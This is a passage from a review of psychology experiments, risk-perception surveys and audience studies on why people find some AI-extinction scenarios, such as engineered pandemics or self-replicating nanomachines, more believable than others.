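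Similarity and belief could also be correlated for other reasons. Someone who knows how surgeons transplant hearts has a precedent for a brain transplant, but he also has some idea of how one might work, and that may be why he thinks it possible. Or people may first decide that an event is possible and then find it easy to think of something similar.

Conlon and Kwon's *Beliefs from Cues* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of similarity from that of information. In their model, a cue with no logical bearing on a question still changes which possibilities come to mind, depending on how much more it resembles one hypothesis than the alternative and how many possibilities it evokes. They asked people to judge the similarities and found that beliefs shifted as the model predicted, so resemblance can affect belief even when it adds no evidence. The experiments do not concern exotic technologies,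 but they make it more plausible that an AI story might seem more or less believable because of what it reminds people of.

### What changes children's minds

Much of the experimental work uses children, because adults already accept most improbable events and there is little room to persuade them further. In 2007 Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children whether various improbable events could happen, such as someone finding an alligator under the bed. As Goulding and colleagues report, children aged four to six mostly said no. Eight-year-olds said yes more often, but still much less often than adults. The children understood what "possible" means, since they answered like adults about eating an apple and walking through a brick wall. They also understood that someone could draw the one red marble from a bag that also held ten blue ones. Other researchers have replicated the main finding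 many times, including in China and Iran.

These children behave rather like the listener who hears about nanomachines and says "That could never happen". Researchers have tried to change the children's minds as an advocate might, either by mentioning something similar that has already happened or by explaining how the event could come about.

Precedents are fairly effective at persuading children that improbable events are possible. Goulding and Friedman, in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, told 120 children aged four to six either ordinary or improbable facts and then asked whether a related improbable event could happen. Children who heard about a person with a pet elephant, for example, were more likely to agree that a person could have a pet zebra. In *Beyond causality*, a dissertation covering experiments with 1,068 children, Goulding found that precedents did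 not lead children to accept improbable events that were unlike the precedent, or impossible events that were similar to it. The effect of precedents appeared in five- and six-year-olds.

Explanations have less effect on their own. In one experiment, researchers explained to children how a juicer squeezes the liquid out of whatever goes into it, using apple juice as the example. This made the children no more willing to accept that someone could drink cauliflower juice. The same explanation did make them more willing when the example was pickle juice, and Goulding and colleagues report that combining an explanation with a precedent in this way worked better than a precedent alone. In other research, six- and seven-year-olds could explain how someone might get a pet peacock, for example from a pet shop, but still denied that it could happen.

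If adults are similar, filling in the missing steps of an argument may not be enough to persuade them. A listener could learn to repeat all six premises of the nanomachine story without believing the conclusion. The comparison with algae would help more, especially together with an account of how the machines would work. But molecular manufacturing is very different from cauliflower juice, so the results may not carry over. Goulding and colleagues warn that children who use a precedent they are given may not normally search for one, and no intervention has made children accept improbable events as readily as ordinary ones.

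Another theory is that children try to think of a way for an event to happen and say it's impossible if nothing comes to mind, while adults look for something that would prevent it, such as a law of physics, and say it's possible if nothing comes to mind. If so, adults who know very little physics should be quite willing to call nanomachines possible, because they can't name any obstacle, and experts should have the strongest doubts. This fits the materials scientist who complained on LessWrong about binding energies. It does not fit the ordinary listeners who reportedly dismiss nanomachines without knowing any reason they wouldn't work, and precedent explains their reaction better.

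An event can serve as a precedent if the listener believes it happened. In one study, religious children were more likely than secular children to think that a character who parted mountains with a walking stick was real. Goulding and colleagues point out that the religious children knew the story of Moses parting the Red Sea. The difference disappeared when researchers used stories less like the religious ones. Remembering a film about nanomachines gives listeners no such precedent, because they don't think its events happened.

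People may also confuse what could happen with what has happened. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* reports that children gave similar answers to the two questions, although they were somewhat more willing to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had. When Khan and Starmans let people choose "possible, but unlikely", both children and adults called fewer events impossible. Some listeners who say that nanomachines are impossible might therefore accept "very unlikely" if offered that answer, and they would disagree with an advocate less than it sounds.

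A third theory is that people mix up what can happen with what is allowed. Adults who have to answer quickly become more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but this doesn't happen with improbable acts. This confusion might make listeners resist any story in which an AI kills everyone. It can't explain why they prefer one such story to another, since killing everyone with a disease is no more acceptable than doing it with machines.

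### Trying to picture it

A second group of experiments tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. In 1978 John Carroll reported that people who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election were more likely to predict that candidate's victory. Later researchers found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think these things more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later offered it.

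The usual explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If that is right, people who struggle to imagine an event should judge it less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by telling students that an invented illness, Hyposcenia-B, was spreading on their campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, and others that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. In each group, some students had to imagine a three-week bout of the disease before judging how likely they were to catch it, while others only read about it first.

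Imagining the disease with the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, while imagining it with the obscure symptoms made them think they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. Presumably, the students who struggled to imagine the disease took their difficulty as a sign that they were unlikely to catch it.

An advocate who asks listeners to "picture a cloud of diamond-like bacteria that build themselves out of air" may be making the same mistake as a doctor who asks a patient to picture an inflamed liver. Some listeners may find the example harder to picture than the general claim it is meant to support, that a superintelligence would find some way to win. If they try to picture it and fail, they may become more doubtful than if they had heard only the general claim.

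But Sherman and colleagues used a disease in both conditions, so their result does not show that people find diseases more believable than other threats. A pandemic story about changes in viral proteins could fail for the same reason, while a nanomachine story about a poisonous kind of algae might succeed. The experiment also measured how likely students thought they were to catch a disease that they had no particular reason to think impossible, so the result may not apply to a technology whose existence is in dispute.

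For pandemics, imagination can also make people's beliefs more accurate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research from a Duke University psychology laboratory during COVID-19, in which Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that facts about the risk corrected people's sense of danger more when paired with imagined consequences. In related work, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission, particularly among older adults. A listener who worries more after picturing a pandemic is not necessarily making an error.

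### Does added detail help?

The conjunction fallacy, the error in the experiment about Linda the bank teller, suggests that detail should make either story more believable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who ran that experiment, also asked people about disasters that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its typical estimate was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for the first.

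The detail worked because it supplied a cause that people already associated with California. Details that don't fit make a description seem less likely, as the Linda experiment also shows. The students thought Linda was less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a feminist, because being a bank teller didn't suit her. That ranking was correct, since adding a detail can't make a description more likely. Their mistake was to rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" because "feminist" suited her.

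This may be the best explanation of why detail could help the pandemic story and hurt the nanomachine story. "An AI kills everyone" gives a listener no specific cause of death. "An AI designs a disease that kills everyone" gives him a cause he already connects with mass death, just as the earthquake gave a familiar cause for the flood. "An AI builds diamondoid bacteria that kill everyone" gives him a cause he doesn't connect with anything, and each further detail about sunlight, atmospheric elements and bloodstreams may lower his estimate, as the bank teller detail did. If so, his estimate should fall with every detail, which is also the logical response, because each detail is another way for the story to be wrong. On this account, the listener judges the nanomachine story more correctly than the pandemic story, where the details make him too confident.

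Vividness is a broader idea that covers how concrete, striking and emotionally interesting a description is. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness on persuasion was "weak if existent at all", though most people who write advertisements or health warnings assume that vivid messages persuade better.

Later evidence gives somewhat more support to the idea that vivid messages persuade people. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Researchers compared vivid messages with plain ones, such as pictures with text or personal testimony with neutral information. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the people who saw the vivid message had a more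 favourable attitude than the average person who saw the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

The true average effect may be smaller. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported non-significant results without the figures behind them, and these probably had small effects. When an experiment had several levels of vividness, they compared only the highest and the lowest. Some of the largest effects also came from small experiments. In three experiments by Amos and Spears on testimonials, the effect on attitudes was 0.37 with 220 people, 0.96 with 84 and 1.52 with 53. The largest of Blondé and Girandola's own four experiments, with 142 students, showed no effect.

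Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, a series of experiments in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, found that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information that comes to mind favours the message. A vivid account of a pandemic will probably remind listeners of COVID-19, which supports the claim that diseases can spread around the world. A vivid account of nanomachines may remind them of bad films, in which case a duller account would be more persuasive. Another proposal is that vivid material distracts people from the argument when it is irrelevant. This has less support, because Blondé and Girandola did not find that effects depended significantly on whether the vivid material matched the argument.

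In 1988 Rebecca Collins, Taylor, Joanne Wood and Thompson found that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but that those who received them changed their attitudes no more than those who received plain messages. This may also be true of the audiences of advocates who say that pandemics work better for them. People may nod along to a gripping story about a pandemic without being any more persuaded than they would be by a plain account. To find out, an advocate would need to know what his audience believed before and afterwards.

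### Tapping out a tune

The experiments on similarity and imagination concern the listener, but Yudkowsky's account of inferential distance also claims that speakers overestimate how much they have made clear. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what you know when judging what someone else will understand.

Elizabeth Newton, in her 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, asked people to choose a well-known song, tap its rhythm on a table, and predict whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to name the song about half the time. Listeners named three of the 120 songs, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads as they tapped and found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

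Pamela Hinds found something similar in experiments published in 1999. She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long a beginner would take to complete a complex task. The people with more expertise made worse predictions. They tended to underestimate the time, and techniques designed to correct the error didn't help them much. Someone who has spent twenty years thinking about superintelligence and molecular machines is therefore probably a poor judge of how much an ordinary listener has understood.

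Neither study tested the other half of Yudkowsky's account, in which the listener takes an unsupported claim as a sign that the speaker is a liar or a fool. Newton's listeners knew that there was a song and that they were missing most of it, but someone who hears about diamondoid bacteria for the first time doesn't know whether the speaker has a fuller explanation. The speaker's confidence doesn't help him tell, since a speaker without one could be equally confident. The tapping study explains why an advocate might fail to make himself understood, and why this might surprise him, but it gives the listener no reason to assume that a better explanation exists.

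The curse of knowledge should affect both stories, but the nanomachine story more. When an advocate mentions a pandemic, listeners already know most of what he has in mind. When he mentions nanomachines, he is thinking of Drexler's designs, the machinery of living cells and years of argument about both, while his audience may think of little more than "tiny robots".

### Does the name matter?

Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2009 that a difficult name affects people's judgments, which is relevant to Yudkowsky's change from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded". They showed students made-up names for food additives and asked how harmful each additive was. The students thought additives with hard-to-pronounce names like Hnegripitrom were more harmful than those with easier names like Magnalroxate. The researchers proposed that people take a name that is easy to process as familiar,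 and what is familiar as safe.

The first experiments used only ten names, five of each kind. In 2017, Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka found the same effect with the original names but not with new ones they made up. The original result therefore seems to have depended on something about those particular names, and offers little support for a general rule about difficult names.

Even if hard-to-pronounce names did make things seem more dangerous, that would not explain why some listeners laugh at "diamondoid bacteria", since the name should then frighten them more than "flu" does. Those listeners doubt that anyone could make the machines, which is a different judgment from how harmful the machines would be. If the name puts people off, it is more likely because of what it reminds them of than because it is hard to say.

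### Belief and accuracy

Some of these experiments have a correct answer to check people's judgments against. An earthquake that causes a flood can't be more probable than a flood, people do sometimes keep peacocks, and Newton could count the songs that listeners recognised. People erred in both directions in these experiments. They overestimated the probability of a flood caused by an earthquake, for example, and were too doubtful that someone could keep a peacock as a pet.

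Goulding and Friedman could sort apples and lightning dinners into possible and impossible in advance, but they could only guess which of their 14 future events will ever happen. Similarity and belief could therefore be strongly correlated whether people were right or wrong about those events. Relying on similarity may even be sensible, since events that resemble real ones are probably possible more often than events that resemble nothing. The experiments measure what makes people believe that an event could happen, and the results would be the same whether self-replicating nanomachines were impossible or someone were going to build them next year.

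## Surveys: dread, familiarity and the dangers people name

Surveys of perceived risk measure how dangerous people think something is, while the experiments on similarity measured whether people think an event could happen. The surveys are usually summarized as showing that people fear hazards that are dreadful and new. Many listeners reportedly dismiss the idea of self-replicating machines that kill everyone as science fiction, although that summary implies they should be terrified, since such machines are both dreadful and new.

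### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Psychologists call this research the psychometric paradigm. It uses people's ratings of a hazard's qualities to explain how risky the hazard seems. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the founding study in 1978. Its 76 participants, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans from an online labour market.

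In the repeat, 33 of the 75 participants judged the risk of dying from each of the 30 items. They ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Handguns had the highest average score, 77, followed by nuclear power with 64. Contraceptives, food colouring and food preservatives had the lowest, 17. All 75 participants then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales.

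| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Loading on unknown-risk factor | Loading on dread factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediacy | immediate harm | delayed harm | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
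| Newness | new | old | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Deaths at once | one at a time | large numbers | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dread | people live with it calmly | gut-level dread | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The scales overlap, since people who rate a hazard as new usually also rate it as poorly known. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions. A loading close to 1 or −1 means that a scale follows a dimension closely. Two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings. Hazards score high on the unknown-risk factor if they seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects, and high on the dread factor if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal.

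The 1978 study also found two factors, but its second was mostly about whether an accident would be fatal. The grouping that psychologists now use comes from later work, especially a map of 81 hazards that Slovic published in 1987. On that map, DNA technology scored near the top for unknown risk and more moderately for dread. Nuclear power was extreme on both factors in 1978. By the time of the repeat, it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but people still thought it the second most dangerous, so a technology can evidently become familiar and still frighten people.

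### What unfamiliarity adds

If people rated an engineered pandemic and a swarm of nanomachines on the same nine scales, they would probably call both involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. They would rate the nanomachines as newer and less well known. The two should therefore get similar dread scores, and any difference in perceived risk would have to come mainly from unfamiliarity.

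The evidence that unfamiliarity makes a hazard seem riskier is weak. In the 1978 study, newness barely correlated with perceived risk (0.05), and only dread and severity correlated significantly. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and long-standing critic of this research, reviewed several decades of it and concluded in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that novelty "carries little weight".

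In the repeat, people gave higher risk scores to hazards that were *better* known. Fox-Glassman and Weber summarised the relationship with an equation:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × (unknown-risk score) + 4.36 × (dread score).

If two hazards are equally dreaded, the one that scores two units higher on unknown risk has a predicted risk about nine points lower. Based on this formula, we would expect people to think nanomachines are less dangerous than a pandemic, and advocates report that they do.

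There are good reasons not to apply the formula to kill mechanisms, though. The best-known hazards on the list include handguns, smoking and cars, and people may know about them because they kill so many. When the researchers entered the nine scales separately, newness did raise perceived risk, by about 14 points per step towards "new", but each step towards "known precisely" by the people exposed raised it by about 17. New hazards are nearly always poorly known, so a list of 30 can't reliably separate the two effects.

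Critics also object that most of these studies average participants' answers before looking for patterns. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) points out that averaging hides disagreement and makes the link between the factors and perceived risk look stronger. With individual answers, the two factors explain only around 20% of the variation in perceived risk. To see how much averaging can matter, suppose that a fifth of the variation in individual answers reflects something everyone shares and the rest is personal and unrelated. Averaging the answers of 33 people shrinks the personal part to a thirty-third of its size, so the shared part makes up 89% of the remaining variation.

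Sjöberg adds that researchers have not measured dread properly, and that repeating a misleading method does not validate it. Adding a factor for how unnatural a hazard seems improves the predictions considerably, but it may not distinguish an engineered virus from an artificial bacterium, since both may seem unnatural. The nine scales also do not always produce the same two factors. When researchers asked Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, control and voluntariness formed a third factor for two of the four.

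The psychometric surveys therefore give little reason to expect novelty to make people fear nanomachines. Dread is a stronger reason to expect fear, but it leaves part of the puzzle unexplained, since machines that enter everyone's bloodstream and kill them all at once should be about as dreadful as any danger.

### Real first, then dangerous?

Everything on the list of 30 exists, so respondents didn't have to decide whether handguns, for example, were real before rating how dangerous they are. One possible solution to the puzzle is that people judge first whether a hazard is real and then how bad it is, and that the psychometric surveys measure only the second judgment. If so, a listener who thinks nanomachines are impossible would dismiss them at the first step and not dread them.

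The two-stage account is a hypothesis, and it is easy to confuse with a simpler one, that people multiply the probability of an event by how bad it would be. People who did this would feel no fear of an impossible event, however horrible, so a separate first stage would not be needed to explain their lack of fear. The two accounts differ when a listener thinks an event is very unlikely but not impossible. With about eight billion people alive, a one in a thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone who multiplied would be seriously worried, while on the two-stage account a listener may dismiss the idea as not real and stop thinking about it.

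In April 2023, YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,000 American adult citizens how likely each of nine causes was to end the human race. It then asked how concerned they were about each cause, skipping any they had called impossible. Just 10% called extinction by AI impossible, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, which had no such filter, also found 46%. People who think extinction by AI is impossible presumably say they are unconcerned anyway, which either account would predict.

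The results for the other causes are more informative.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

An alien invasion would be new, involuntary, poorly understood and presumably very frightening, so it should score high on both psychometric factors. Yet of the nine causes, it concerned people least and the fewest thought it likely. Evidently, even a hazard with these qualities can leave most people calm if they don't expect it to happen. This is the closest result in these polls to the reaction advocates describe. But every cause on the list has the same outcome, so people who multiplied probability by severity would also rank the causes by probability alone.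 Only the act of God doesn't fit this pattern, since many people who thought it likely were not concerned, perhaps because they trust God or think nothing can be done.

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, surveyed Americans before 2024 about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. According to Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, the most common estimate was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Around 30% of people gave a figure below 5%, including 13% who said zero. One would expect roughly this pattern, with a cluster near zero and a wide spread above it, if some people had ruled the danger out and the rest were judging how large it is, but also if people simply disagreed a lot and liked round numbers.

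None of these surveys tests the hypothesis directly. A researcher could test it by telling some participants to assume that a laboratory has already built a self-replicating nanomachine, then asking everyone to rate nanomachines and an engineered pandemic on the psychometric scales. If the assumption made nanomachines as frightening as the pandemic, disbelief must have been reducing the fear. To distinguish the two-stage account from multiplication, the researcher could also vary how horrible the deaths sound. On the two-stage account, this should not change the ratings of people who give the machines a very small chance of existing.

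Recombinant DNA research is an awkward case for the hypothesis, at least if "real" means that the harm has happened before. This research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, alarmed the public in the 1970s when its dangers were still hypothetical. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that leading scientists soon regretted mentioning the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. Scarier scenarios got more publicity, and people forgot that nobody had seen any of these dangers. Slovic and his co-authors think that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem riskier.

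If that were always true, people who kept hearing about nanomachines would become more afraid of them. The difference may be that the DNA laboratories existed and the scientists who worked in them gave the first warnings. Listeners only had to imagine an accident, whereas with nanomachines they also have to imagine the technology, and the warning comes from people who don't build it.

### What people think of nanotechnology

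Public opinion about nanotechnology gives a partial check, because for years most people had barely heard of it. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published a national telephone survey of 1,536 Americans. Most knew little about it, but they expected more benefits than risks and felt more hopeful than worried. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices.

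Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined the results of this and other surveys in 2009. People who expected mainly benefits outnumbered those who expected mainly risks by three to one, and about 44% were unsure. The researchers found no strong link between knowing little about nanotechnology and being averse to its risks, though studies of earlier technologies had led them to expect one. This agrees with Sjöberg's view that novelty matters little, and it counts against the idea that people automatically fear whatever they don't understand.

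The surveys mostly concerned materials, medicines and consumer products. People can accept these without believing that anyone could build a machine that copies itself out of air, so the same people might not have taken self-replicating machines seriously. The results do suggest that the word "nanotechnology" alone doesn't make the public scoff. If audiences laugh at the AI scenario, they are probably reacting to something more specific, such as the idea of machines copying themselves or killing people.

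Also in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how information about nanotechnology affects people's opinions of it. They gave some participants a balanced account of its risks and benefits and gave others no information. The account divided people by their values. Those who favour free markets and individual choice became more positive, while those who favour equality and collective responsibility became more worried. Overall, the account did not make people more favourable. Polls had suggested that it would, because people who said they knew about nanotechnology liked it better.

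This is a problem for a speaker who hopes to close the inferential distance by explaining more. In Kahan's experiment, the people who got the account all read the same facts, yet their opinions diverged. The earlier polls could not have shown this, because people who choose to learn about nanotechnology probably already liked the sound of it. Still, the participants were weighing a technology's benefits against its risks. Whether a machine can exist is a more factual question, and people's values may affect their answers less.

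### Which dangers people name

In the first of these polls, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of extinction, and weighted the answers to represent the population. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%. Climate change and an asteroid impact also came ahead of AI. The pandemic figure is lower than one might expect if people find pandemics more believable than exotic technology.

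The form of the question greatly affects the results. If people can choose only one danger, someone who thinks nuclear war slightly more likely than a pandemic has to choose nuclear war, and the survey doesn't record their opinion about pandemics. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss instead asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things that could lead to extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. Climate change came first with 58%, and pandemics came third with 37%. Elsey and Moss compare these answers with a 2023 British YouGov poll in which people could pick up to three causes from a list.

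| Poll | What people did | Nuclear war or weapons | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | Picked the likeliest cause | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| YouGov, United States, 2023 | Rated their concern about each cause | 66% | 53% | 46% |
| British poll of 2023, as given by Elsey and Moss | Picked up to three from a list | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Named three causes unprompted | 42% | 37% | 9% |

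Pandemics rank ahead of AI in every poll, by a ratio that ranges from barely more than one to about four. When people think about how humanity might end, a pandemic seems to come to mind often as a second or third possibility, but rarely as the first. That complicates the claim that audiences find pandemics credible, unless the claim means only that they believe a disease could kill millions. However, the polls asked about pandemics in general, and an AI that designed several diseases to work together might seem deadlier than anything respondents had in mind.

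The polls also present AI and pandemics as competing answers, although in the advocate's story the AI causes the pandemic. A person who expects this could pick either. The answer "AI" identifies the killer but not the method, so its low ranking doesn't show what people think of nanomachines, which none of these polls listed.

People chose AI much more often when it was on a list. In the 2024 survey, 9% named it unprompted, while 17% picked it from the list in the earlier British poll. The British percentages should all have been lower, because people in that poll seem to have picked about two answers, while nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three. The figure for pandemics was lower, at 29% from the list compared with 37% unprompted. As a share of all the answers given, AI rises from about 3% unprompted to more than 8% from the list, and pandemics rise from about 12% to 14 or 15%.

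Elsey and Moss offer two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, until they see AI on a list and learn that it is an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, an idea can sound absurd in public even to people who privately believe it.

Rethink Priorities looked for signs of such embarrassment by asking people to guess what others think. It estimated that 9% of Americans considered extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The mean guess was 18% and the median was 13%. People who hide a view may reveal it when they describe what others think, so the gap could mean that some respondents understated their own concern. But people may also be bad at guessing, and the researchers say they can't tell from their data which explanation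 is right.

Naming a cause can also raise concern. Before mentioning any cause in its American poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 53% were concerned about a pandemic ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so, although anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons has reason to fear extinction in general. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error people also made about the California earthquake and flood. Naming AI made little difference, since 46% were concerned about it and the three-point increase is no larger than the poll's margin of error.

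Lists can also lead people to underestimate what has been left out, which matters for the argument that an AI would find some other way if one method failed. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. Students who saw all six main reasons gave 7.8% to "all other problems". For another group the researchers removed three of the reasons, so "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only about doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

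A listener who hears about two kill mechanisms and rejects both may similarly conclude that little danger remains, because the methods nobody mentioned don't come to mind. The choice of examples would then matter more than it logically should. The comparison is imperfect because cars are known to fail in ways the students could not see, while the sceptic doubts that the AI's other methods exist.

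People also tend to name dangers they have seen reported. Slovic and his co-authors describe studies in which people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers carried more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as from disease. So diseases don't naturally come to mind more easily than other dangers. Unlike pandemics, ordinary illnesses kill one person at a time and make dull news. COVID-19 has presumably made pandemics much easier to recall.

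People more familiar with AI were more concerned about it. In the American YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using a chatbot might make a dangerous AI easier to believe in, as the similarity experiments would suggest. But adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and if young people also use AI more, age could explain some of the difference.

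These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has changed a lot since. Rethink Priorities called its results a snapshot and warned that events and media coverage could shift opinion substantially. The effects of question format are more likely to still hold than the percentages.

### Why people reject the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and company heads signed it. Survey researchers later asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed, and why. They sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and each explanation could count under several themes.

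| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

About ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction, and two objected that AI is not physical. Hardly anyone asked how a computer program could kill people, the question that advocates expect. The most common objection, from just over a third of those who disagreed, was that other problems, such as climate change, matter more. The wording may have encouraged this comparison by putting AI next to pandemics and nuclear war.

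Some respondents who said only that AI won't cause extinction may have found the idea absurd without saying so. The researchers also caution that people may not know their real reasons and may make up respectable ones afterwards. For example, someone who thinks the idea sounds silly might write that there are more urgent problems.

The statement also didn't say how AI would kill people, so those who disagreed weren't reacting to a specific mechanism, whether one that sounds absurd, like diamondoid bacteria, or one that sounds believable, like a designed disease. The complaint that the risk sounds like science fiction rarely appeared, which should somewhat reassure advocates who worry about it, but only if they also leave out the mechanism.

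## Studies of audiences who hear the case for AI risk

Most people who answer polls about AI have heard little of the argument that it could kill everyone. If they dismiss the danger because they lack the background, a proper explanation should change newcomers' views the most and hardly change the views of people who already know the argument.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly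 permanent and severe loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
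| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Inferential distance predicts this pattern. Newcomers lacked some steps of the argument, which Soares supplied, while the self-described experts already knew them. But the pattern would look the same if newcomers were easier to persuade. People who have just heard an able speaker, and don't yet know what his critics say, will often move towards his view whether or not it is right. A good talk on why AI is harmless might have moved the same 15 people in the opposite direction.

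Two other results favour the second explanation. Before the event, people who had heard little gave about the same estimates as people who had heard a lot. If missing background causes doubt, the people who had heard little should have started lower. Afterwards, people with less prior exposure tended to give *higher* estimates than people with more (a correlation of −0.25). If the talk had only filled in missing steps, newcomers should have ended up roughly where the well-informed already were. However, newcomers who attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more open to its message than most, which could hide a lower starting point among newcomers in general.

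Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so even the direction of the change could be due to chance. Kestin and Soares also take people's increased confidence as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker can also make people more confident.

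Few people who dismiss AI risk seem to have attended Soares's talk, which is a larger problem for using the study to test why people dismiss it. The median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Of the 89 people in the study, 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

The study had no control group and only one speaker, who co-wrote both the study and the book. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the organisers wanted them to. The question about prior exposure came only at the end of the survey, when someone shaken by the talk might conclude that they had known very little before. The survey had no question about how people thought an AI would kill them, so the results can't show whether any particular mechanism made the case more or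 less convincing.

### Short arguments and headlines

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, got a less flattering result from four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

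In the first poll, which showed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 left them unchanged. In the main poll, which had about 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

So the same explanation may raise or lower belief depending on whether people also see the objections. The Harvard audience heard objections too, but Soares was there to answer them. People who had fully closed the inferential distance would know both the objections and the replies, so neither format shows what they would think.

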